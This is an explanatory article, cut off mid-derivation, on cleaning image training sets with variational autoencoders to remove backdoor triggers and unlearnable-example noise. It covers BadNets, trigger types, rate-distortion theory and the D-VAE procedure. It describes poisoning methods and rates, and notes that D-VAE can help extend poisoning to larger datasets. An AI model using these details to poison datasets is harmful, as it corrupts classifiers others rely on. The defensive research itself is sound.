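# Cleaning training images with variational autoencoders to remove backdoor triggers and nuisance attributes

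## What are triggers, nuisance attributes and variational autoencoders?

Cleaning training images with a variational autoencoder (VAE) is a preprocessing step for image classifiers, the neural networks that learn from labelled examples to sort pictures into classes. A VAE compresses an image into a short, noisy code and rebuilds the image from that code. The code is too small to hold everything in the original, so the rebuilt image loses some information. A defender rebuilds the whole training set this way and trains the classifier on the results, hoping to remove patterns an attacker planted or properties irrelevant to the task, such as the background. Defenders need this step because people who build large datasets often collect pictures from the internet, and strangers may have altered some of them.

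### The sticker on the stop sign

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg were among the first to demonstrate the effect of altering a training set, in *BadNets* (2017). They used 8,612 photographs of US traffic signs, divided into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They pasted a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note relative to the sign, onto copies of stop-sign photographs and changed each copy's label from "stop" to "speed limit". They then trained a standard object-detection network on the clean and altered photographs together.

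Training adjusts a network's weights until its outputs match the labels. When a picture of a stop sign with a yellow square is labelled "speed limit", the sign's shape and colour suggest a different label, so the network learns to use the square instead. Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in the network's last convolutional layer that were active if and only if the square was present. The network trained on the mislabelled pictures averaged 89.3% accuracy on clean pictures, against 90.0% for a network trained only on correctly labelled ones. It classified 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs. When the researchers stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the network labelled the photograph a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

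The yellow square is a trigger, a pattern that makes the model give the attacker's chosen output. The learned link from the square to "speed limit" is a backdoor. Backdoored models are evaluated by their clean accuracy, which is their accuracy on unaltered test images, and by the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered test images they assign to the attacker's target class. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2022) computes the attack success rate only on images from other classes, since an image of the target class would get the target label anyway. Both measures are high when an attack succeeds, so an ordinary accuracy check does not reveal the backdoor. Average accuracy can also hide a large drop in one class. When Gu and colleagues used a picture of a bomb as the trigger, average clean accuracy fell by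 only 2.9 points, but accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%.

The poisoning rate is the share of training images that the attacker has altered. In an experiment on handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues succeeded with a poisoning rate of 10%. Much lower rates can suffice. Guo and colleagues describe an attack on face recognition that succeeded more than 90% of the time with roughly one altered image in ten thousand. At that rate, a person checking a sample of the data would almost certainly find no altered images.

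The stop-sign attack is an example of dirty-label poisoning, in which the altered images carry wrong labels. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker alters only images that already belong to the target class, so their labels stay correct. This is harder to spot, but Guo and colleagues explain that it is also harder to do, because the network can classify such images by their normal features without relying on the trigger. Attackers have compensated by using stronger patterns or adding them to more images. One attack in Guo and colleagues' survey superimposes a faint ramp or wave of brightness on 20% or 30% of the images in the target class, although a later one needed only 0.5% of the class.

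Gu and colleagues assumed that the attacker trains the model and then hands it over. The victim never handles the training data, so they cannot clean it. Cleaning is possible in what Guo and colleagues call partial control, where the attacker contributes poisoned images, and perhaps their labels, but the defender trains the model.

### Kinds of trigger

Attackers have moved a long way from yellow squares, mostly in search of triggers that people will not notice. The main kinds are these:

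- A patch overwrites a small block of pixels. *VDC* (2023), a study of how to clean datasets with multimodal language models, used a white square of 21 by 21 pixels on images of 224 by 224, which is less than 1% of the area.
- A blended trigger mixes a second picture faintly into the image. Each affected pixel becomes $\lambda$ times the trigger plus $(1-\lambda)$ times the original, with $\lambda = 0.2$ in one example that Guo and colleagues show.
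- A warping trigger adds no picture at all, and instead shifts the pixels along a slight, smooth distortion.
- Small bounded noise changes many pixels by amounts too small to see. It can be the same on every image, or a network can compute different noise for each one.
- A natural object, such as a pair of glasses or a reflection in a window, looks like part of the scene. Someone can wear the glasses in front of a real camera.

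These differences matter for cleaning because a VAE loses some kinds of detail much more readily than others. A patch is small but has full contrast. Bounded noise covers the whole image and barely changes any single pixel. Warping shifts local textures slightly but leaves almost all of them intact, and an image model is likely to reproduce glasses.

### Unlearnable examples

Much of the evidence on VAE cleaning concerns a different kind of poisoning, called unlearnable examples. These are correctly labelled images with small perturbations that make a model trained on them fail on normal images. *Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) proposed them as protection for people who do not want companies to train on their photographs. The method searches for noise that drives the training error on each image close to zero. This leaves training little to correct, so the network learns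 hardly anything from the picture itself.

Huang and colleagues limited the noise to 8/255, meaning that each pixel value changes by at most 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. They added it to every training image of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. A ResNet-18, a common mid-sized image network, reached 94.77% accuracy on clean test images after normal training and 19.93% after training on images that each had their own noise. When all images of a class shared one noise pattern, accuracy fell to 16.42%, compared with 10% for random guessing.

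A backdoored model works normally unless an image contains the trigger, whereas a model trained on unlearnable examples fails on ordinary images. Cleaning a backdoored dataset should therefore lower the attack success rate while preserving clean accuracy. Cleaning unlearnable examples should restore clean accuracy, and there is no attack success rate to report because there is no trigger. *Purify Unlearnable Examples via Rate-Constrained Variational Autoencoders* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which supplies much of the VAE evidence, classes backdoors as integrity attacks and unlearnable examples as availability attacks. Its method targets unlearnable examples.

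The border between backdoor triggers and unlearnable noise is not sharp. Guo and colleagues describe a clean-label backdoor attack that sets the blue value of one pixel to zero in every training image of the target class. The network learns to treat that pixel as evidence for the class, so it assigns any image with the trigger to that class. But it also fails on unaltered images of the class, because they lack the altered pixel. Unlearnable noise causes the same failure across a whole dataset. This similarity is a reason to expect results on one threat to be somewhat informative about the other, but it is a weak reason when the trigger is a high-contrast patch on a small share of the images, since the noise in unlearnable examples is faint and usually added to all of them.

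### Nuisance attributes

A nuisance attribute is a property of an image that the task does not need but that a model may learn to rely on. If nearly every picture of a gull in a training set shows the sea, a classifier can score well by detecting the sea, but it is then likely to misclassify a gull in a car park.

The sea behind the gull and the sticker on the stop sign affect training in much the same way, because both predict the label in the training data and neither is part of what the label describes. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Defense via Deconfounded Representation Learning*, call trigger patterns "nuisance factors". In their account the attack is a confounder, a common cause of two things that have no direct link. The attacker changes both the image and the label, and the network learns the resulting correlation as if it were a property of the class. The correlation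 is also easy to learn. In their experiments, the loss on poisoned images had dropped to nearly zero after five passes through the data, while the network was still far from fitting the clean images.

Nuisance attributes differ from triggers in practical ways. Nobody planted the sea background, so there is no target class and no attacker to exploit the link, and the errors affect ordinary users with unusual pictures. A trigger is added to an image that has a definite clean version, and most training images do not contain one, whereas every photograph has lighting and a background. A cleaner cannot delete the lighting. At best it can make the lighting uniform, or at least unrelated to the label.

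Whether an attribute is a nuisance also depends on the task. The sea in a photo is a distraction for a bird species classifier, but it is what a landscape classifier has to identify. A VAE trained only to reconstruct images gets no information about which task the user has in mind.

### How a variational autoencoder works

Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced the VAE as a way to fit a probabilistic model to data such as images. It consists of two neural networks. The encoder takes an image $x$ and outputs two lists of numbers, the means $\mu$ and the standard deviations $\sigma$ of a Gaussian distribution, with one mean and one deviation for each coordinate of the latent code. The program then draws a code $z$ at random from that distribution:

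$$z = \mu + \sigma \odot \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is fresh random noise and $\odot$ multiplies the lists entry by entry. The decoder turns $z$ into a reconstruction $\hat{x}$.

Writing the draw as a mean plus scaled noise lets ordinary gradient descent train the encoder and decoder together. Training requires calculating how a small change in each weight would change the loss, and one cannot differentiate through a bare random draw. When all the randomness is in $\epsilon$, which does not depend on any weight, the derivatives pass through $\mu$ and $\sigma$ to the encoder. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) calls this the reparameterization trick. Kingma and Welling found that a single draw per image was enough when they trained on batches of 100.

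For cleaning, the usual form of the loss on one image is

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \underbrace{\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2}_{\text{distortion}} + \lambda \, \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal{N}(\mu, \sigma^2)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big)}_{\text{rate}}$$

Distortion is the squared pixel error between the image and its reconstruction. The rate is a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It compares the code distribution for this particular image with a fixed standard Gaussian that is the same for all images, and for Gaussians it has a simple form:

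$$\mathrm{KL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j \big(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma_j^2\big)$$

If the encoder outputs $\mu_j = 0$ and $\sigma_j = 1$ for some coordinate on every image, the decoder receives pure noise there, so the coordinate carries no information about the image and adds nothing to the KL penalty. If it outputs $\mu_j = 2$ and $\sigma_j = 0.1$, the decoder receives a fairly precise number, and the coordinate adds about 3.8 nats, or 5.5 bits, to the penalty. The total penalty, averaged over all images, is an upper limit on how much information the code can hold about the image. Zhang and colleagues derive the same inequality for the internal representation of a classifier in their backdoor defence.

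The weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly the loss penalizes information in the code. Kingma and Welling's original objective is a lower bound on the log-probability of the data. It equals the expected log-probability of the image given the code, minus the KL term. If the decoder's output is a Gaussian with a fixed variance $s^2$, the log-probability equals $-\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 / 2s^2$ plus a constant. Multiplying the bound by $-2s^2$ and dropping the constant gives the loss above, with $\lambda = 2s^2$. Raising $\lambda$ therefore permits larger pixel errors, and the reconstruction loses details that take a lot of information to encode but reduce the error only slightly. These details may include a trigger. Yu and colleagues replace the rate with the larger of the rate and a target value, so reducing the rate below the target does not reduce the penalty.

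An ordinary autoencoder also has an encoder and a decoder, but it maps each image to one exact code and minimises distortion alone. Only the length of the code limits how much information it can hold, and this limit is weak because a single real number with unlimited precision can hold any amount of information. A VAE adds noise that reduces the code's precision, and the rate term penalises the encoder for restoring it. *Autoencoders* (2020), a survey chapter, presents the VAE as a major improvement in what autoencoders can represent. VAEs are attractive for cleaning because the user can adjust how much information is retained.

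Vector-quantised autoencoders limit information in another way. The encoder produces a grid of vectors, and the program replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a learned list, the codebook. The code is then a grid of whole numbers, each giving an entry's position in the codebook. An 8 by 8 grid with a codebook of 512 entries holds at most 576 bits. The designer sets this limit in advance by choosing the sizes of the grid and the codebook, whereas a VAE can encode more information about a complicated picture than about a plain one.

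### From cleaning queries to cleaning training data

Passing suspect images through an autoencoder began as a defence against adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker perturbs slightly at query time to fool a model whose training was not tampered with. Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, trained autoencoders on normal images only and put them in front of a finished classifier, so that a perturbed query would come out looking more like a normal image. On handwritten digits, the classifier then got more than 99% of adversarial images right for nine of the ten attacks they considered, all by attackers who did not know the autoencoder's parameters. When Meng and Chen gave the attacker those parameters, every adversarial image got through, and later that year *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017) rejected the defence. Hwang, Park and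 colleagues (2019), in *PuVAE*, replaced the plain autoencoder with a VAE that takes a class label as an extra input. It rebuilds each query once for every possible class and passes on the version closest to the query. Against one strong attack, this raised a digit classifier's accuracy from 0.43% to 90.80%, but a CIFAR-10 classifier that scored 82.13% without an attack recovered only from 9.88% to 36.36%. Researchers later applied purification to poisoned training data, and Yu and colleagues used VAEs to clean unlearnable examples before training. *SemPurify* (2026) divides current backdoor purifiers into methods that clean training sets and methods that clean inputs at query time.

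Meng and Chen had normal images from which their autoencoder could learn what a normal image looks like. A defender cleaning a poisoned training set may have no images known to be clean, so Yu and colleagues train their VAE on the poisoned images themselves. The VAE then sees the attacker's pattern as often as the classifier would, and the cleaning works only if the VAE fails to reproduce the pattern the classifier would have learned.

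## Why would a variational autoencoder drop a trigger?

A classifier learns a trigger because the trigger predicts the label. The VAE's loss contains no labels, so reproducing the trigger lowers the loss only by reducing pixel error, and a 3 by 3 pixel patch covers less than 1% of a 32 by 32 image. Cleaning relies on the fact that a trigger can determine a classifier's output while having little effect on the VAE's loss.

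### What a pattern costs

The VAE's loss is the distortion plus $\lambda$ times the rate. Suppose that encoding one more pattern would lower the average distortion by $\Delta D$ and raise the average rate by $\Delta R$. The loss falls only if

$$\Delta D > \lambda\,\Delta R$$

Both sides are averages over the training set. Reproducing a pattern found on one image in a hundred can therefore reduce the average error by at most a hundredth of the error the pattern causes on that image.

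The comparison comes from rate-distortion theory, Claude Shannon's account of how little information is needed to describe something when the description may be wrong by a set average amount. As *How Neural Losses Shape VAE Latents* (2026) explains, the VAE's loss mirrors a relaxed version of Shannon's problem, which puts a weighted penalty on rate, the amount of information used, instead of fixing the permitted distortion in advance. Each weight gives a different point on a curve of trade-offs between rate and distortion. According to *Multi-Rate VAE* (Bae, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a VAE with a weight near zero resembles an ordinary autoencoder, and with a very large weight the code may carry nothing about the image. A defender rarely knows in advance which weight will remove a trigger, and trying several is slow. In one comparison, training eight VAEs with different weights took about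 38,500 seconds, while a single network that Bae and colleagues designed to take the weight as an input learned the whole curve in about 5,000.

The rate is an upper limit on the information in the code, so it can overstate how much the code holds. *Towards Effective and Robust Neural Trojan Defenses via Input Filtering*, which uses a VAE to clean queries sent to backdoored classifiers, splits the average rate into two parts. The first is the information that the code holds about the image, and the second is the mismatch between the overall distribution of codes and the standard Gaussian, which gives the decoder no information about a particular image. Partly for this reason, *A Rate-Distortion Perspective on the Emergence of Number Sense* (2025) describes the VAE's loss as an approximation to Shannon's problem. *Fixing a Broken ELBO* (2017) recommends reporting rate and distortion separately,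 because a single combined score can hide large differences in how models behave. Two VAEs with the same total loss might well differ in whether they reproduce a trigger.

Besides a low rate, a trigger can vanish because the code has too few coordinates to hold it, or because the decoder trained only on clean images and never learned to reproduce it. These causes often occur together in real VAEs, but each responds differently to the poisoning rate and the defender's settings. A linear VAE lets us work out each one exactly.

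### The linear case

In a linear VAE, the encoder and decoder only multiply by matrices and add constants, apart from the usual noise added to the latent code. A linear VAE would clean photographs poorly, but its optimal parameters have an exact formula.

An image with $n$ channel values (the red, green and blue intensities of its pixels) is a point in $n$-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a pattern of changes, such as "the bottom corner gets brighter", and the variance along it measures how much the training images differ in that pattern. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction of greatest variance, then the next greatest, and so on, such that the amounts of these patterns in the images are uncorrelated. Probabilistic PCA turns this into a model in which each image is the average image, plus Gaussian amounts of a few principal directions, plus noise. *Don't Blame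 the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* (Lucas, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) proves that the best linear VAE matches the best probabilistic PCA model. The columns of its decoder are the principal directions, suitably scaled.

Because the directions are uncorrelated, one can solve for each separately. Let $y$ be an image's distance from the average along one direction, with variance $v$ over the training set. The encoder outputs $z = wy + \sigma\epsilon$ and the decoder outputs $\hat{y} = uz$. The decoder has noise variance $s^2$, as before, and the rate now also has a weight $\beta$, so that $\lambda = 2\beta s^2$. Writing $\tau = \beta s^2 = \lambda/2$, the average loss in this direction is

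$$(1-uw)^2 v + u^2\sigma^2 + \tau\,(w^2 v + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2)$$

The first term is the error from rebuilding $y$ at the wrong scale, the second is the error from noise in the code, and the third is the weighted rate. Setting the derivatives with respect to $w$ and $\sigma^2$ to zero gives

$$w = \frac{u}{u^2+\tau}, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{\tau}{u^2+\tau}$$

These are one-dimensional versions of the encoder formulas that Bae and colleagues derive. Substituting them back leaves a loss that depends only on $u$:

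$$\tau\left[\frac{v}{u^2+\tau} + \ln\frac{u^2+\tau}{\tau}\right]$$

If $v$ is greater than $\tau$, this is smallest at $u^2 = v - \tau$. Otherwise it is smallest at $u = 0$, where the decoder ignores the coordinate. Averaged over the code's noise, the VAE multiplies $y$ by $uw$, which comes to

$$uw = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\tau}{v}\right)$$

A linear VAE therefore drops every direction whose variance is at most $\tau$ and shrinks the others towards the average. It rebuilds half the amplitude of a direction with variance $2\tau$ and 90% of one with variance $10\tau$. In *Posterior Collapse of a Linear Latent Variable Model*, Wang and Ziyin (2022) prove the same threshold for a broader family of linear models. Multiplying their encoder and decoder gains gives the same fraction of the amplitude rebuilt.

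Each direction that the VAE keeps uses $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(v/\tau)$ nats of rate. This equals Shannon's minimum for describing a Gaussian quantity with an average squared error of $\tau$, so for Gaussian data the linear VAE achieves the best possible trade-off between rate and squared error.

Posterior collapse occurs when a latent coordinate carries no information about any image. Most researchers treat it as a fault. If every coordinate collapses, the decoder produces the same picture each time. Wang and Ziyin suggest that partial collapse may be desirable, since dropping weak directions removes noise. A defender relies on partial collapse because it is how a limited rate removes a trigger.

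### Short codes and clean decoders

If the limit is on code length instead, a linear VAE with $k$ coordinates can keep at most the $k$ directions of greatest variance. Wang and Ziyin compare a high rate weight to soft thresholding in statistics, because it removes some directions and shrinks the rest. They compare a short code to hard thresholding, because it removes the weakest directions and leaves the rest unchanged. A short code therefore keeps a trigger if fewer than $k$ natural patterns vary more than the trigger does.

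Whether code length or the rate determines what a VAE drops depends partly on whether the VAE learns its decoder's noise variance. Lucas and colleagues show that in probabilistic PCA, the best-fitting noise variance equals the average variance of the directions that the code leaves out. At the usual weight of $\beta = 1$, this puts $\tau$ below the variance of the kept directions, as long as the discarded ones are weaker, so code length decides what disappears. A defender who wants the rate to decide has to fix $\lambda$ by hand.

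Even a very short code can hold a common trigger. In *Effect of backdoor attacks over the complexity of the latent space distribution*, Chacón and Najafirad (2020) trained an ordinary autoencoder with linear layers and only five code coordinates on handwritten digits. They had added a rectangle to the bottom right corner of every image of one digit. When they generated new images from the codes of clean digits, the rectangle appeared, even in samples of some other digits that had never carried it. They were studying how a backdoor trigger changes the code and did not use the autoencoder to clean a training set.

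Training the decoder only on clean images also helps remove a trigger. The variance in the trigger's direction is then only the natural variance, so the poisoning rate of the suspect images has no effect. A linear decoder can only combine patterns it learned from clean images, so it reproduces the part of the trigger that resembles those patterns and loses the rest. Do and colleagues trained their query filter on clean images, but they warn that an autoencoder complex enough to capture every detail will still reproduce triggers. They therefore add the rate term. They also add a classification term that penalises the filter when the cleaned image no longer gets its correct label. A defender with a poisoned training set and no clean images has to rely on rate and code length.

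### A constructed example

Suppose, with hypothetical numbers, that a checkerboard trigger covers 3 by 3 pixels in three colour channels, or 27 values in total. It shifts these values alternately up and down by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, so its squared size is $27 \times 0.5^2 = 6.75$.

If a share $p$ of the training images carry the trigger, independently of the rest of the image, the trigger adds $p(1-p) \times 6.75$ to the variance in its direction. The factor $p(1-p)$ is the variance of a variable that equals 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. Neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar values, so natural images vary little in a checkerboard direction. This example uses a natural variance of 0.01 and $\tau = 0.1$, which gives $\lambda = 0.2$.

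At a poisoning rate of 1%, the total variance is $0.01 + 0.0099 \times 6.75 \approx 0.077$. This is below 0.1, so the linear VAE drops the trigger. At 10%, the total is about 0.62 and the VAE rebuilds $1 - 0.1/0.62$, or 84%, of the trigger's amplitude. The VAE starts to rebuild the trigger above a poisoning rate of about 1.35%, where $p(1-p) \times 6.75 = 0.09$.

A VAE that drops the trigger leaves every image with the average amount of the pattern, so it does not restore poisoned images exactly. At 1% poisoning, this shifts each of the 27 values by 0.005. The shift is the same whether or not the original image carried the trigger, so a classifier cannot use it to tell poisoned images from clean ones.

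A uniform bright patch that raises the same 27 values by 0.5 has the same squared size as the checkerboard, 6.75, but brightness often varies between patches of a photograph. If each value had a standard deviation of 0.25 and all 27 rose and fell together, the natural variance in this direction would be about 1.7. Even a VAE trained entirely on clean images would then rebuild $1 - 0.1/1.7$, or 94%, of the patch.

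| Trigger | Natural variance | Rebuilt after training on clean images | Rebuilt at 1% poisoning | Rebuilt at 10% poisoning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Checkerboard | 0.01 | 0% | 0% | 84% |
| Uniform bright patch | 1.7 | 94% | 94% | 96% |

The defender would have to raise $\tau$ from 0.1 to at least 1.7 to remove the bright patch. The linear VAE would then also drop every natural pattern with a variance below 1.7, so the classifier could not use them.

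The calculation does not depend on how visible a trigger is to people. Noise of 8/255 on all 3,072 channel values of a CIFAR-10 image is hard to see, but its squared size is about 3.0, nearly half that of the checkerboard. Whether the VAE keeps the noise depends on how it is spread over directions. If the noise differs from image to image and covers all 3,072 directions evenly, it adds only about 0.001 to the variance of each, too little to make a linear VAE with $\tau = 0.1$ encode it. If a tenth of the images share one noise pattern, that pattern adds about 0.27 in a single direction, and the VAE keeps much of it. Unlearnable noise computed separately for each image probably lies between these extremes, because images of the same class tend to get related noise. Yu and colleagues support their VAE defence with theorems about such noise.

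A linear VAE drops a pattern if it is rare or weak enough and unlike the ways natural images vary, whether or not an attacker added it. A harmless marking that appears on a few unusual birds can fall below the same threshold as a trigger.

### What the linear model leaves out

Real VAEs are nonlinear, but several experiments suggest the variance threshold still describes them fairly well on ordinary images. In *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) shrank CIFAR-10 photographs to 8 by 8 grey pixels, standardised them, and found that the largest variance in any direction was 23.78. A nonlinear VAE stopped encoding anything once its decoder variance passed about that value. A convolutional VAE, the kind used for images, also stopped encoding anything about pictures of clothing when the rate weight passed the predicted 22.15.

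Wang and Ziyin tested the loss of individual directions on handwritten digits, where the five largest variances were 5.12, 3.74, 3.25, 2.84 and 2.57. As they raised the rate weight past each of these values, the images their nonlinear VAE generated became more blurred and less varied, until it produced a single constant picture. Lucas and colleagues changed the decoder variance instead and counted a coordinate as collapsed if its rate was below 0.01 nats on at least 99% of images. In a digit VAE with 200 coordinates, the collapsed share fell from 90% to 27%, 3% and zero as they lowered the variance from 10 to 1, 0.1 and 0.01. In a larger VAE for faces, the share did not fall steadily (81%, 3%, 33% and zero), although the total rate rose at every step.

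None of these experiments included a trigger. They used patterns that vary across most of the data, whereas a trigger is present on only a few images. This difference matters because a nonlinear VAE can use rate on the poisoned images alone. A linear decoder cannot do this without adding reconstruction error to the clean images, because it passes the noise in a coordinate through to every picture.

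In the checkerboard example at 1% poisoning, a nonlinear VAE has a lower loss if it keeps the trigger that the linear one drops. Suppose its encoder gives one coordinate mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for ordinary images, which uses no rate, and mean 4 and standard deviation 0.3 for triggered images. The decoder draws the checkerboard only when the coordinate exceeds 3. Each triggered image then uses about 8.75 nats, or 0.0875 averaged over the training set, which adds $0.2 \times 0.0875 = 0.0175$ to the average loss. The decoder also draws a checkerboard on about 0.13% of ordinary images by mistake, which adds another 0.009. The total is about 0.027, whereas dropping the trigger adds 0.067 in pixel error.

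The 1.35% threshold therefore applies to the linear model and does not establish a safe poisoning rate. The collapse measurements give little reassurance either. If fewer than 1% of images carried a trigger, a coordinate that encoded it on those images and nothing on the rest would still count as collapsed under Lucas and colleagues' definition.

The example also relied on the trigger appearing independently of the picture's content, which it doesn't in a clean-label attack. If most images of the target class carry the trigger, a decoder can partly predict it from class features already in the code, at little or no extra rate. This may be why the rectangle in Chacón and Najafirad's experiment showed up in samples of other digits that resembled the poisoned one. The linear formula still applies here, but to directions that mix the trigger with class features, so the trigger's own variance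 no longer determines whether it survives.

The formula also assumes a squared-error loss, but many modern VAEs replace squared pixel error, at least in part, with a perceptual loss, which compares images by the features a neural network extracts from them. *How Neural Losses Shape VAE Latents* points out that this breaks the usual squared-error assumption. A trigger's squared size then no longer measures how much the VAE lowers its loss by reproducing the trigger. The formula also takes the variances as given, whereas a VAE has to learn from a finite set of images. In *High-dimensional Asymptotics of VAEs*, Ichikawa and Hukushima (2023) analysed a minimal VAE and found that it needs a relatively large dataset to reach the high-rate part of the curve. They also found that above a certain rate weight, the code collapses however large the dataset is.

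Training may drop a trigger even when keeping it would lower the loss. In the checkerboard example, a VAE that ignores the trigger gains nothing from encoding it slightly, because small changes to the encoder and decoder behave almost linearly and the variance is below the threshold. Only a large change lowers the loss, so a rare trigger may disappear because gradient descent does not reach the better solution. Wang and Ziyin acknowledge that their theory describes the best solutions, not how training reaches them. They also cite evidence that stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, favours solutions that use few directions, which would help the defender.

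## How is a whole training set cleaned, step by step?

Before cleaning a training set, a defender must choose which images the VAE learns from, how much information its latent code can carry, and which images to replace with their reconstructions. The most detailed procedure is D-VAE, which Yu and colleagues built to clean unlearnable examples before training.

### Which images the VAE learns from

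If the VAE is trained on trusted images, the poisoning rate does not matter, as in the linear model. But the trusted images must resemble the suspect ones, because a VAE blurs whatever it has not learned to reconstruct. A defender with plenty of trusted images could train the classifier on them and discard the suspect set, so trusted images help most when there are enough to train a VAE but too few to train a good classifier.

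Some cleaners for unlearnable examples require more trusted data than a real user would have. *BridgePure* (2024), a paper on breaking this kind of data protection, compares what several of them need. AVATAR uses a diffusion model (a generative network that turns noise into pictures in many small steps) trained on the unprotected version of the same dataset. Anyone who had that version would have no reason to clean the protected one. LE-JCDP fine-tunes a diffusion model on the test set, so the cleaner is trained on the same pictures later used to score the classifier, which probably inflates the results.

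D-VAE trains on the suspect set itself and needs no other images. In *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) criticize generative cleaners, including D-VAE, for requiring a lot of auxiliary data. That criticism applies to the diffusion-based cleaners but not to D-VAE.

A VAE trained on the suspect set may learn the attacker's pattern. Yu and colleagues use this in D-VAE, which has a second decoder meant to learn the pattern so that the defender can subtract it.

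### How much to keep, and what to replace

A defender can limit the rate by fixing its weight $\lambda$ in the loss, but then has to train the VAE to find out what rate results. Yu and colleagues avoid this by setting a target for the rate, which settles near the target when $\lambda$ is large enough.

Their targets for CIFAR-10 are 1.0 in the first stage of cleaning and 3.0 in the second. These can hardly be total nats per image, since one nat can distinguish only about three equally likely pictures. They are presumably averages over parts of the code, and a defender with a different VAE could not simply copy them. A more portable guide is the quality of the reconstructions, which Yu and colleagues measure by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a logarithmic measure of how close two images are:

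$$\text{PSNR} = 20 \log_{10} \frac{255}{e}$$

Here $e$ is the root-mean-square error on the 0 to 255 scale, and a higher PSNR means a closer match. The first target gives a PSNR of 20 to 22 decibels, or a typical error of 20 to 26 levels per channel value. The second gives about 28 decibels, or 10 levels. Both errors exceed the 8-level limit on most unlearnable noise. Even the looser VAE therefore changes each picture more than the attacker did, so the cleaning succeeds only if its changes affect a classifier less than the attacker's noise does.

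Replacing every image avoids the need to find the altered ones and gives all classes the same slight blur. Replacing only suspect images preserves more detail, but it can make blur a clue to the target class, because all the triggered images in a dirty-label backdoor attack carry the target label. The classifier could then learn the blur in place of the trigger. Images wrongly flagged in other classes would weaken this clue, since they would be blurred too.

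### The extra decoder

In a single rate-limited reconstruction, a rate tight enough to remove most perturbations also removes much of the picture, and loosening it to keep the picture leaves some of the perturbations in. D-VAE avoids this tradeoff by estimating the perturbation separately.

The method starts with an ordinary encoder and decoder, which turn an image $x$ into a reconstruction $\hat{x}$. It adds one learned vector for each class, called the class-wise embedding, and an auxiliary decoder. The auxiliary decoder takes the vector for the image's label and the image's latent code, and outputs $\hat{p}$, an estimate of the perturbation in that image.

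The defender has no examples of the true perturbation $p$ to train this decoder on. Yu and colleagues use the residual $x - \hat{x}$, which is everything the main decoder failed to rebuild, as a substitute. The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2}_{\text{distortion}} + \underbrace{\|(x-\hat{x})-\hat{p}\|_2^2}_{\text{error in predicting the residual}} + \lambda\,\max(\text{rate},\, R)$$

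where $R$ is the rate target. When $R$ is small, the reconstruction contains little of the perturbation, so the residual contains most of it.

The residual also contains fur, leaves, edges and other detail that the code was too small to store. At 20 to 22 decibels, the residual's typical size is 20 to 26 levels, so noise of at most 8 levels can account for only about 10% to 16% of its squared size, and this detail makes up the rest. Subtracting the whole residual from the image would just give the blurred reconstruction.

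The auxiliary decoder separates the perturbation from fine image detail because it receives so little information. A network trained on squared error learns to output the average of the residuals that fit its inputs. Fine detail differs from one picture of a dog to the next and mostly averages out, while a pattern that the attacker added to every dog picture remains. Yu and colleagues describe such perturbations as having low class-conditional entropy, meaning that little information is needed to describe them once the class is known. If every image of a class carried the same noise, the class vector alone could specify it.

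Noise that varies a lot within a class is harder to predict. According to Yu and colleagues, D-VAE can separate the noise from the image for six of their eight test attacks. The exceptions are targeted adversarial poisoning and self-ensemble protection, which both compute adversarial noise for individual images.

They check the separation by adding the predicted perturbations to clean images and training a classifier on the result. If the classifier fails on normal test images, the auxiliary decoder has captured something that works as poison. In one test, they trained D-VAE on altered versions of about 500 CIFAR-10 images, 1% of the training set, then used it to generate perturbations for the other 49,500. Classifiers trained on the combined set reached 10.09% accuracy for error-minimising noise, the method of Huang and colleagues, and 15.58% for noise made of coloured blocks. D-VAE can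 evidently also help someone with a small poisoned dataset poison a larger one.

### Two rounds of cleaning

The whole procedure trains D-VAE twice and makes three passes over the data:

1. Train D-VAE on the suspect images with the tight rate target, 1.0 for CIFAR-10.
2. Subtract the predicted perturbation $\hat{p}$ from every image. The pictures stay sharp, because the defender keeps $x - \hat{p}$ and discards the blurred reconstruction.
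3. Train D-VAE again, this time on the output of step 2, with the looser target of 3.0.
4. Predict and subtract the perturbation a second time.
5. Pass the results through the second D-VAE and save the reconstructions $\hat{x}$.

The defender then trains an ordinary classifier on the saved images with their original labels. Nothing about the classifier's own training has to change.

The first round uses the tight rate because subtraction can remove only what the reconstruction has lost. If the main decoder rebuilds a pattern accurately, that pattern is missing from the residual, and the auxiliary decoder has no access to it. The tight rate leaves as much of the perturbation as possible in the residual. Once the strongest patterns are gone, the looser rate in the second round is less likely to preserve harmful ones, and the final images can keep more detail.

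### Why a strong perturbation should fit the code badly

Yu and colleagues give a theoretical reason why a rate limit should weaken the most damaging perturbations. They consider two equally common classes and divide an image's features into two groups. The features $v_c$ differ naturally between the classes, while the features $v_s$ differ only after the attacker changes them. Within each class, the two groups are independent of each other, and each is Gaussian with the same covariance in both classes.

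The best possible classifier for the altered data goes by the sign of

$$w_c^\top (v_c - m_c) + w_s^\top (v_s - m_s), \qquad w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu^0 - \mu^1)$$

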